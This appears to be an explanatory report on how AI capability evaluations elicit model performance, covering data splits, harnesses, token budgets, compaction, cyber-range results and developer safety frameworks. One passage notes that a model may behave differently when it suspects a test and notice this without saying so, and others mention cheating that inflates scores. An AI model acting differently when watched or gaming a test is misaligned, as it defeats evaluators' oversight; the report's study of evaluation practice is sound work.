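A year later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave numbers for separating data in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Evaluators who follow it divide a benchmark's items into three non-overlapping sets.

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Experimenting by hand and getting to know the model's behaviour |
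| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts, parameters and other elicitation settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The reported score, once tuning is complete |

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while they tune. If a benchmark isn't already split into tuning and evaluation sets, they should split it themselves and record how they allocated the items. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

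To see how much damage the mistake can do, suppose a team writes twenty variants of a prompt and the wording in fact makes no difference. With every variant, the model is truly right half the time. The team tries all twenty on the same 25 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. Some variants will therefore get 10 items right and others 15, purely by luck. If the errors are independent, the best of twenty is expected to come out about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, at about 69%. A team that reports this score has a 19-point improvement that does not exist. And it doesn't take unusual luck: about two times in three, at least one of the twenty variants will get 17 or more of the 25 items right.

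Real errors would not be fully independent, because all the variants share the same questions and model. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected best score falls to about 63%, and 13 points of that are still due to chance.

The size of the illusion depends on how many variants the team tries and on how many items. In each case below, every variant has a true accuracy of 50% and the errors are independent.

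| Variants tried | Best score on 25 items | On 100 items | On 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| 100 | 75% | 63% | 56% |

A larger tuning set helps a good deal, because with only 25 items the team would mostly be picking prompts that scored well by luck. The International Network says in a footnote that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark doesn't need to use 70–80% of it for tuning.

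When the team then runs its winning prompt on items it did not use for tuning, the expected score is 50% again, because the earlier gain was luck. The UK institute's rule about reporting negative results helps readers detect such luck, and it also saves colleagues from repeating the failed attempts. A reader who knows that nineteen other prompts lost can judge how much of the winning score may be due to luck.

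But a team following the rule still has to choose which twenty prompts to try. Suppose all twenty reword one instruction, and giving the model a Python interpreter would have raised its true accuracy to 80%. A team that never thinks of the interpreter will report 50% from properly separated data, and a reviewer who checks the split will find nothing wrong. Splitting the data guards against inflated scores but doesn't correct the low scores that under-elicitation produces. It helps the search only by letting a team try a thousand things on the tuning set without inflating the final score. For the search itself, the International Network suggests clearer task instructions, formatting that suits the model, and adjustments to settings such as reasoning effort.

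### The price of a small evaluation set

Holding items back makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 items and the team keeps 25 for the final test, a score of 50% on those 25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. An interval that wide is little help in deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold of, say, 60%.

Some well-known benchmarks are not much larger. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Under the suggested proportions, the evaluation set would contain about 40 to 60 of them, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 to 16 points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 385 questions in the evaluation set, or more than 1,500 in the whole benchmark if the evaluation set is a quarter of it.

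The International Network recommends several trials per item, which helps up to a point. A score varies partly because the model may answer the same item differently each time, and partly because the team could have drawn a different set of items. Repeating trials reduces only the first kind of variation. Suppose the model's chance of success is spread evenly across items, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. With 25 items, the standard error is 10 percentage points with one trial per item, 6.8 with five, and would still be 5.8 with unlimited trials.

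Better statistics can recover some precision, although a 25-question test still only measures how a model does on those 25 questions. In a separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some items being harder than others. Using data from 22 models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that this approach often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

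Cross-validation, a technique from machine learning, is another remedy. The team divides the items into, for example, five parts, tunes on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test, so every item contributes to the final figure. But the tuning has to start from scratch each time, and a person who has read the questions can't forget them. The method therefore suits automated prompt optimisation much better than tuning by hand.

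In its current work on time horizons, METR reverses the International Network's proportions, using a small development set and a larger test set that it runs six times. METR mostly picks among existing harnesses and publishes a number that people compare across years, so it needs a precise final measurement. The International Network's larger development set suits a newcomer who has to tune prompts for an unfamiliar model. But the Network doesn't explain this tradeoff, and a team that adopts its starting proportions for a small benchmark may tune its model well and have too few test items left to tell how good it is.

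A clean split between tuning and evaluation sets also can't fix a problem that both sets share. If the correct option on a four-option multiple-choice benchmark tends to be the longest, a prompt that encourages long answers will do equally well on both sets. The score will fall only on ordinary questions that lack this pattern.

### Settings, serving and refusals

Outside the data split, the International Network relies mostly on reporting duties and named practices.

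| Matter | What the network asks for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Three disjoint sets with starting sizes | Setting |
| Prompt changes | Iterate, by hand or with a language model | Named practice |
| Sampling parameters | Document and justify the choice | Reporting duty |
| Reasoning effort | Match it to the objective and report it | Standard, with a reporting duty |
| Provider and serving | Record the provider and known details | Reporting duty |
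| Safeguards | Record whether they are on, and why | Reporting duty |
| Trials per item | Run several, within the budget | Named practice |
| Logs | Keep full logs, with a list of what to record | Procedure |
| Transcripts | Read failed and anomalous runs, sort the failures | Named practice |
| Degraded serving | Compare early results with published scores | Named practice |

Sampling parameters control how a model picks its next token. Temperature makes the choice more or less random, while top-k and top-p limit how many candidates the model chooses from. The International Network warns that results can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests from different customers. Evaluators have to justify their parameters but get no recommended values, which is probably wise because good values differ between models.

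Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort generally costs more and improves the score, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. The number of attempts matters just as much under *pass@k*, which counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving an item at each independent attempt, pass@1 gives 20% and pass@10 gives 89%. Evaluators should choose a scoring rule that reflects what they want to measure and say which one they used. The network refers readers to the UK institute's findings on cyber tasks for the effect of larger token budgets.

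A model's capabilities can also depend on who runs it. Two companies may serve the same open model with different context lengths or degrees of quantisation (the rounding of a model's internal numbers). An evaluator who records only the model's name omits a possible explanation for the score.

The guidance is least detailed on refusals. The International Network suggests searching the transcripts for typical refusal phrases and admits that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals. It also says that evaluators who have tried to break through a model's safeguards should record their methods and the effects. But it leaves adversarial testing of safeguards out of scope, so a team whose model refuses half the questions will learn how to report the refusals but little about how to reduce them.

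The network also doesn't say what an evaluator with little money should do first, which may be the most practical question for many third-party evaluators.

### Reading transcripts without spoiling the test

The International Network comes closest to a full procedure in its instructions on record-keeping, which are specific enough that two teams following them would keep much the same records. Evaluators should keep the model's inputs and outputs, any interactions with its environment, and the logs of any other model used for grading. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the exact version of the code, and tag each run as debugging, development or final.

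Using the archive takes more skill. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. They should then sort the failures systematically, but the network provides no categories comparable to METR's spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. If there are too many transcripts to read, a language model can scan them, provided people have labelled a representative sample to check its accuracy. Much of what evaluators know about reading logs is still in blog posts and internal reports.

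The guidance offers no remedy for some of the problems evaluators may find. For example, a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and it may notice the test without mentioning it. The International Network asks evaluators to report any such awareness the model expresses and to discuss how it may have affected the results.

Reading transcripts can also conflict with the rule about unseen data. Suppose a team finishes its tuning, runs the evaluation set and finds in the transcripts that the model put a fifth of its answers in a format the grader couldn't read. For debugging, the network advises teams to document the problem, consider rerunning the affected items and record any fix. That seems right for a broken grader. But if the team fixes the problem by rewording the prompt, it has used the evaluation set for tuning. One team might call the rewording a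 bug fix and report the new score, while another might leave the score alone or look for fresh items. METR's 2024 procedure at least specifies which failures a team may correct at this stage.

Preregistration would help here. The International Network defines it in its glossary as agreeing on the approach before collecting data and calls it best practice, but the sections on running an evaluation contain no step for it. A team can't preregister prompt ideas it hasn't had yet, but it could write down in advance how it will split the data, which score it will report, and what kinds of fault would justify a rerun.

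### "Performance optimisation" in the NIST draft

The International Network treats "elicitation" as another name for "performance optimisation", the term NIST uses in NIST AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST makes it one of four principles for designing a protocol, alongside comparability, external validity (whether test conditions resemble real use) and cost control, according to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

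These principles conflict. If an evaluator gives every model the same prompt, some models may do badly only because the prompt doesn't suit them. If the evaluator tunes a prompt for each model, the scores may reflect how hard the team worked on each. The International Network separates scoring, which should always be the same for every model, from prompts and settings, which may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This doesn't settle how much tuning each model should get. If an evaluator spends a week on one model and an afternoon on another, the comparison is poor even though the scoring is identical.

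When NIST released the draft, it asked readers which of the practices were established and which were only emerging. It took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since; in July the network was still linking to the initial public draft. The NIST centre responsible has changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

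NIST did not plan to publish the comments, but some contributors posted their own. The most relevant to elicitation comes from Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task, and that a trivial rewording of the instructions can make it fail. They call these findings preliminary and note that the set of benchmarks was limited. They think sensitivity to prompts is more pervasive than NIST's draft suggests, and they want NIST to require repeated runs of each task (they use five), with systematic changes to the wording and other conditions.

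In the NIST AI 800-2 draft, the number of trials is a setting that the evaluator weighs against cost. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same average can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which a developer can then work on, while the other may fail unpredictably on different tasks each time.

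A tester looking for dangerous abilities wants to know the best performance any wording can draw out, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds has to deal with all the wordings its customers will use, so the average over twenty paraphrases is more informative than the best result. Repeated runs would improve dangerous-capability tests too, since a team that runs each prompt once can easily mistake a lucky prompt for a good one.

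NIST lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make it a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation. For elicitation, this would let outsiders look for fixable failures themselves instead of trusting the team's summary.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mostly covers other matters, but it points out that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. The Box Commons asks NIST to address evaluation for certification. If an insurer bases a premium on a score, the choice of prompts and settings directly affects the premium, and "document and justify" may be too loose an instruction for the party that pays it.

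### Agents and people, left to others

The International Network treats tests of AI agents as out of scope. It says many of its practices also apply to these tests, but that agents raise further questions about scaffold design, reliability and the isolated computer environments they run in. It refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's example protocol and two research papers for those questions.

There is a reasonable case for this. The network expects new third-party evaluators to start with automated tests, often on existing benchmarks, and a short guide they can follow may help them more than a long one that is too hard for them. Question-and-answer tests are also simpler. If ten governments had waited until they agreed on how to build a scaffold, they might have published nothing in 2026, or something that was soon out of date.

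Elicitation probably makes the most difference with agents. Someone writing prompts for a multiple-choice test can change little besides the wording and the reasoning effort, while someone building an agent also chooses its tools, memory, retries and when it stops. Many of the abilities that worry governments, such as breaking into a computer network, show up only over many steps. For this harder case, the references lead to an unfinished American draft and version 0.1 of a METR protocol from March 2024, which no longer quite matches how METR measures models.

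The network's reference to METR makes sense partly because METR thought its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities, even though it wrote the protocol for a specific kind of threat. METR's way of sorting failures would also fit many question-and-answer tests, and it supplies the categories that the network's own advice on transcripts lacks. But the network presents METR's work as further reading on agents, so people who evaluate chatbots will probably never open it.

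The network also excludes human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with, say, an internet search. For these, it refers readers to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the European and global-risk programmes of RAND, an American research organisation. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the term in EU law.) The paper covers uplift studies and benchmark tests, from design to documentation, and draws on psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning. It also addresses developers with legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

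The wider scope matters because in an uplift study the participants do the eliciting. If a novice writes poor prompts and gives up early, the tester can't simply treat this as a flaw in the setup, since real novices do the same. But if an hour of training would have made the participants much better, the study may understate what a motivated person could achieve. A benchmark tester can tune the prompts and measure again, whereas an uplift tester would have to train the participants and would then no longer be measuring untrained novices.

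### The developer's score as a check

The International Network tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate any substantial discrepancy. The aim is to catch cases where the evaluator is running a degraded version of the model, perhaps because of heavy quantisation or a mistake in the chat template.

The network proposes to do this with the exploratory set, which has two to five items. A set that small can reveal only large faults. Suppose the developer reports 80% accuracy and a serving problem has lowered it to 60%. If the team investigates whenever the model gets two or fewer of five items right, it would catch the problem about 32% of the time, and it would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time when nothing is wrong. To catch the problem four times in five with a similar rate of false alarms,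 the team would need about 30 items, which it could take from the tuning set. Five items are enough to detect a broken template that makes every answer unreadable.

The check is useful because evaluators need to tell a weak model from a broken setup, and comparing their result with a known score is the easiest way to do it. For similar reasons, METR advises trying the whole process on a familiar reference model. An outside team that skips the comparison may publish a score far below what every user gets, which would discredit the team more than the model. The network's wording also allows for published scores from other sources, so evaluators don't have to rely on the developer's figures.

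An outside team that checks its setup against the developer's score may stop improving the setup once the scores match, even if the model could do better. In an invented example, a developer reports 70% for a model that could reach 85% with a better harness. An outside team first scores 55%, then fixes a bug and gets 71%. It stops there because it has reached the developer's score. The agreement looks like independent confirmation, but the team used the developer's score to decide when to stop. Had the developer published 85%, the same team would have kept going and might have found the better harness.

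In practice, the check is also more likely to catch some errors than others. The International Network asks evaluators to investigate any large discrepancy, but it presents the comparison as a test for degraded serving, so evaluators will look hardest when their own score is the lower one. They have less reason to ask whether two matching scores are both too low. If a developer publishes its score but not how it elicited the model, an evaluator can't tell whether a ten-point gap comes from the serving, the prompt or the number of attempts.

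An evaluator could check whether the model is running properly, while relying less on the developer's figures, by making the comparison on a public benchmark and recording the score before and after any changes. The evaluator could then move on to private tasks for which the developer has published no figure. On those tasks, the team would again have to decide for itself when it had tried hard enough.

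## Choosing the harness and the budget: OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

The International Network leaves the design of agent harnesses to other documents. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is largely about harnesses and the budget a model gets to work with inside them. OpenAI points out that testers used to treat models as chatbots that answer a question and stop, but current models use tools and keep track of their work over many steps, so the harness matters more.

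### A harness for each kind of claim

OpenAI wants evaluators to decide first what claim a test should support, because the right harness depends on the claim.

To claim that a model can do something, the evaluator should use the "strongest credible" setup, which is the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. To claim that one model is better than another, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and run both models in the same harness, or in a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI thinks tailoring a harness to every model and task would be ideal but impractical. It cites METR's time horizons as a good use of fixed harnesses. To make a claim about safeguards, the evaluator should use a harness that makes the attack as strong as the relevant attacker could make it.

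In an invented example, model A solves 60% of a set of tasks in a shared harness and model B solves 50%, but B solves 75% in a harness built for it. The shared run supports the claim that A does better in that harness, but not that B can solve only half the tasks, so it would be the wrong test for a government that wanted to know B's limits.

The size of the fixed budget also affects a comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in task length was roughly 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two evaluators could therefore both hold the budget fixed, as OpenAI asks,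 but choose different budgets and disagree about how far ahead the newest model is.

OpenAI doesn't advise evaluators on which budget to fix for a comparison. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK institute, recommends comparing models across a wide range of matched budgets, so that readers can see where the models diverge.

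### Compaction

In a long task, the record of commands and their output eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The harness can then end the run, or drop the oldest messages and perhaps lose a password that the model found an hour earlier. With compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary, which the model usually writes, and the run continues.

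OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, and OpenAI concludes that a harness without it under-elicits some models. The playbook's text doesn't give the size of the improvement. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports a pass rate of 93.33% on its ranges, against 73.33% for GPT-5.4, and credits the newer model's persistence. Those percentages fit a set of 15 ranges, so the gap would be three ranges. If OpenAI tested compaction on the same set, a difference of one or two ranges could easily be luck.

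But simple arithmetic also suggests that compaction should help. Token budgets in this kind of test usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The first step then costs 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and *n* steps cost

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

A record that grows like this fills a 200,000-token context window at step 200, when the run has used about 20 million tokens in total. If the harness can't shorten the record, the run ends there, even if the budget is 100 million tokens.

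McFadyen and colleagues describe their compaction in enough detail for others to copy it. Their harness summarises earlier turns once the record passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. It uses the default method in Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software, so another team could install Inspect and get much the same behaviour.

OpenAI's playbook gives no such threshold and no advice on what the summary should keep, which is probably the harder question. If a summary records that the model found a password but leaves out the password itself, the model has to find it again. Two teams that both use compaction could therefore get quite different results.

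### From 10 million tokens to 100 million

OpenAI's main evidence on budgets comes from the UK institute's tests on cyber ranges. By OpenAI's account, models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their scores had not levelled off at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the gain is 59 percentage points or a 59% increase. If it is a 59% increase, the largest gain would, for example, take a model from an average of 10 attack steps to about 16.

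One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, then extract data from a protected database. A human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gives the model a simple agent loop with standard hacking tools, uses compaction, and scores how far it gets. For models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI averaged 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens each but only five of up to 100 million, so the figures for the largest budgets are the least certain.

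The finding that performance had not levelled off holds for three of the five models whose results McFadyen and colleagues examined on this range. Those three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The paper treated a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low level and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one, though Mythos Preview still did not complete every step on average.

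According to AISI, no model it tested completed the whole range on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, and could easily have concluded that no model was capable of the attack.

If a model's score is still rising at the token limit, that score is a lower bound, because the limit only determines when the tester stops the run. A run that would finish the task at 60 million tokens counts as a failure under a limit of 50 million and as a success under a limit of 100 million. A run that succeeds under one limit also succeeds under any higher one, so raising the limit can only increase the success rate or leave it unchanged. If the rate is still rising at the limit, some of the runs counted as failures were probably unfinished.

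This reasoning depends on a scoring rule that credits a run for any correct answer submitted during it. McFadyen and colleagues allow up to 999 submissions in a run and count the best. For runs without feedback, they also tried counting only the first or the last submission, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If only the last answer counts, using more tokens can lower a score. Cheating, or luck when there are only five runs, can also inflate a supposed lower bound.

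A flat curve doesn't prove that the model can't do better. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness and warn that a better one might have produced gains where theirs did not.

Extra tokens help much more on some kinds of task than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling the usual 16 million tokens added 0.3 points.

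Results also depend on how the harness uses its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, ten short attempts produced a correct answer to 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt with the same total budget. Letting the model resubmit within a run added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking a medical question gets no such signal.

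If evaluators record the token count at which each run succeeds, one set of long runs shows whether the score is still rising, and they don't need to repeat the test at each smaller budget. The long runs still take a lot of compute. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when larger budgets stop solving new tasks, and to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

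### What a success costs

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a successful solve, since a low success rate may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. AISI credits the measure to Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average and should expect to pay

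*c* / *p*

In the UK institute's tests, as reported in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Suppose an attempt costs $80 (an invented price). The expected cost of a success is then $80 / 0.1 = $800. A 10% success rate looks poor in a table of results, but $800 is very little for a criminal group that wants to get through a company's network. (The range has no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder.)

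One success in ten attempts also gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the expected cost per success could be anywhere from $180 to roughly $32,000. A report that gives only "$800 per success" doesn't show readers how uncertain that figure is.

AISI and Irregular also use cost per success to choose a budget. They expect it to be high when the budget is tiny, because almost nothing succeeds, and to fall as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. They suggest looking for the budget at which it is lowest.

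Cost per success can mislead if an evaluator averages over tasks. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In AISI's own tests, the average run with a limit of 50 million cost around $10, which would make a success cost about $33. If a run with 2 million tokens costs $1, a success costs $20, so the small budget looks cheaper. But the 5% could consist of five easy tasks in a hundred that the model always solves, while another 25 tasks need the larger budget. Even a thousand short attempts would solve none of those 25. To see this, the evaluator has to calculate the cost for each task separately.

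Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which came out with the model and before OpenAI's playbook, omits details a reader needs to interpret its results. On 11 multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The higher success rate alone would cut the cost per success by a factor of about 2.9, so the cost per attempt seems to have stayed about the same. But the paper gives no costs in dollars, so a reader can't tell whether a success costs $50 or $5,000. It also gives no turn limit and doesn't describe the harness.

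### What the playbook pins down

| Matter | What OpenAI asks for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | State which kind of claim it supports | Reporting duty |
| Harness for a capability claim | The strongest credible setup | Standard |
| Harness for a comparison | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance | Named practice |
| Long runs | Compaction, for models that benefit | Named practice |
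| Budget | What a capable user would reasonably use | Standard |
| Score still rising at the limit | Call it a lower bound | Reporting duty |
| Cost per success | Report it where repeated attempts make sense | Reporting duty |
| OpenAI models | Run at least a baseline through Codex | Close to a procedure |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing | Silence |

The playbook is most specific about reporting. OpenAI wants evaluators to identify the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness and the safeguards, and to report the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. Evaluators should also describe the tasks, explain their elicitation, and say how they looked for cheating, refusals and other distortions.

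Published evaluations often leave out these details. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including papers, developers' model cards and leaderboards, that report results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no turn limit, and 34 didn't state how many times the model tried each task. If evaluators followed OpenAI's list, readers could at least tell whether a weak result was due to a small budget.

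OpenAI's standard for the harness leaves much more to the evaluator's judgment. One evaluator could take "capable user" to mean a professional hacker with a free afternoon, another could take it to mean a criminal group with $100,000, and both could defend their choice as credible. OpenAI shows that memory, tools and retries matter, but the playbook doesn't explain how to build an agent to someone who has never done it. OpenAI describes building strong harnesses as an open research area, which may be a good reason for not writing step-by-step instructions.

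The one concrete instruction is to run a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI calls this a "common floor" for its own models, meant to ensure that nobody tests them only through a stripped-down interface. The instruction is precise mostly because it names a specific piece of software. Two teams that install the same version of Codex get the same agent loop and tools without having to agree on a description, but they would still have to choose the settings and the budget.

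A team may stop at a floor, as it may at a developer's published score, when it could have done better with a harness made for the task. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. That seems riskier, because OpenAI can develop Codex together with its own models, but other companies can't develop it with theirs. Using several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would make such an advantage easier to spot.

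### Guidance that only evaluators see

OpenAI may have written down the missing instructions on how to build a strong harness, at least for its own models. They would be in the "specific maximum-elicitation guidance" that it shares with evaluators and does not appear to have published.

Elicitation know-how can take several forms, and an outside reader's access depends on which.

| Form | Example | Who can inspect it |
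|---|---|---|
| Published | The 130,000-token threshold in McFadyen and colleagues | Anyone |
| Built into released software | The agent loop in Codex | Anyone who can read the code |
| Written but shared privately | OpenAI's maximum-elicitation guidance | The evaluators who receive it |
| Unwritten | A researcher's sense that a model is about to give up too early | People who work with the researcher |

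Know-how is often built into software before anyone writes it down. A researcher notices that a model loses track of long tasks, a colleague programs a remedy, and eventually somebody documents it. Compaction is one remedy that has been documented. OpenAI's public developer documentation lists a guide to it in the menu beside the page *Evaluation best practices*, so OpenAI has made more public than the playbook suggests. But software usually records what its makers chose and not why. A team can copy a threshold of 130,000 tokens without knowing whether 100,000 would suit its model better.

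OpenAI doesn't explain in the playbook why it keeps the guidance private. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the general terms for outside assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements so that OpenAI can share nonpublic information with them. OpenAI also reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it includes, techniques and technology that an assessor learns about through the work are confidential. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

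There are decent reasons for such terms. Evaluators often test a model before its release, and advice on eliciting its capabilities may describe features that OpenAI has not announced. Instructions for getting the best hacking performance out of a model would also help hackers. Some of the advice would be of little use to most readers. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible, to gauge the worst case, it asked outsiders to review the method instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so.

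However, secrecy makes the results harder to judge. OpenAI's playbook lists "elicitation guidance" among the evidence that a report on a capability claim should contain. But the contract excerpts favor secrecy, and the playbook's reporting list makes an exception for security and confidentiality. An evaluator that follows both the list and the contract terms may be able to disclose only that it received a guide, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

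A reader then can't tell how independent the result is. Suppose three outside teams each report that a model solves about 70% of a set of tasks. If they worked out their methods separately, their agreement is good evidence that 70% is roughly what a skilled team gets, but if all three followed the same guide from the developer, they may have missed the same technique. This can happen even if the developer hid nothing, since its own staff may not have thought of the technique either. Evaluators without a contract start without the guide, which alone may explain a lower score from them.

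Closer contact with a developer's staff could give evaluators some unwritten know-how. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, deeper access to assess its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering technical documentation and discussions with its researchers and engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so they won't directly test how well outsiders elicit capabilities.

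The access also has limits. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This could matter a good deal for elicitation, because staff are likely to share tips on Slack that nobody puts in a guide.

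Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but Apollo may explain how these affect its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A similar right would also be useful in capability tests, because an evaluator could disclose which parts of a private guide it used and whether it found improvements of its own, without publishing the guide.

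Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did. Google signed the September 2026 White House document committing companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. An evaluator with excellent access may still not know how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, and these pledges do not commit developers to explaining how.

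## How much elicitation is enough: industry reports, developers' frameworks and the EU code

A developer's own staff, like the outside evaluators whom OpenAI advises, could always try one more prompt, so someone has to decide when they have tried enough. Companies address this, if at all, in their safety frameworks, and the European Union does so in its Code of Practice. Under most of these answers, staff should keep trying until they have got as much out of the model as an imagined attacker would. How much work this takes depends on who the attacker is, and the developer usually describes the attacker.

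### What Anthropic took out

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic was to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level. An auditor could have confirmed that a team followed the 1% setting, but not that it used the compute well.

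In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with two general requirements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Testers had to match the efforts it expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic had found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and it thought the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also stopped fixing the tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold.

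The policy still explained what matching an adversary involved. Until early 2026, staff had to assume that attackers might break through a model's safeguards or steal the model, so they had to test versions without safety training. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to do some basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, which is close to METR's 2024 list. On the two-teams scale, this was a standard with a few named practices.

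Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains no elicitation standard. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example with capability evaluations, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy still describes attackers, now in its capability thresholds, but no longer commits Anthropic's testers to matching them. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities.

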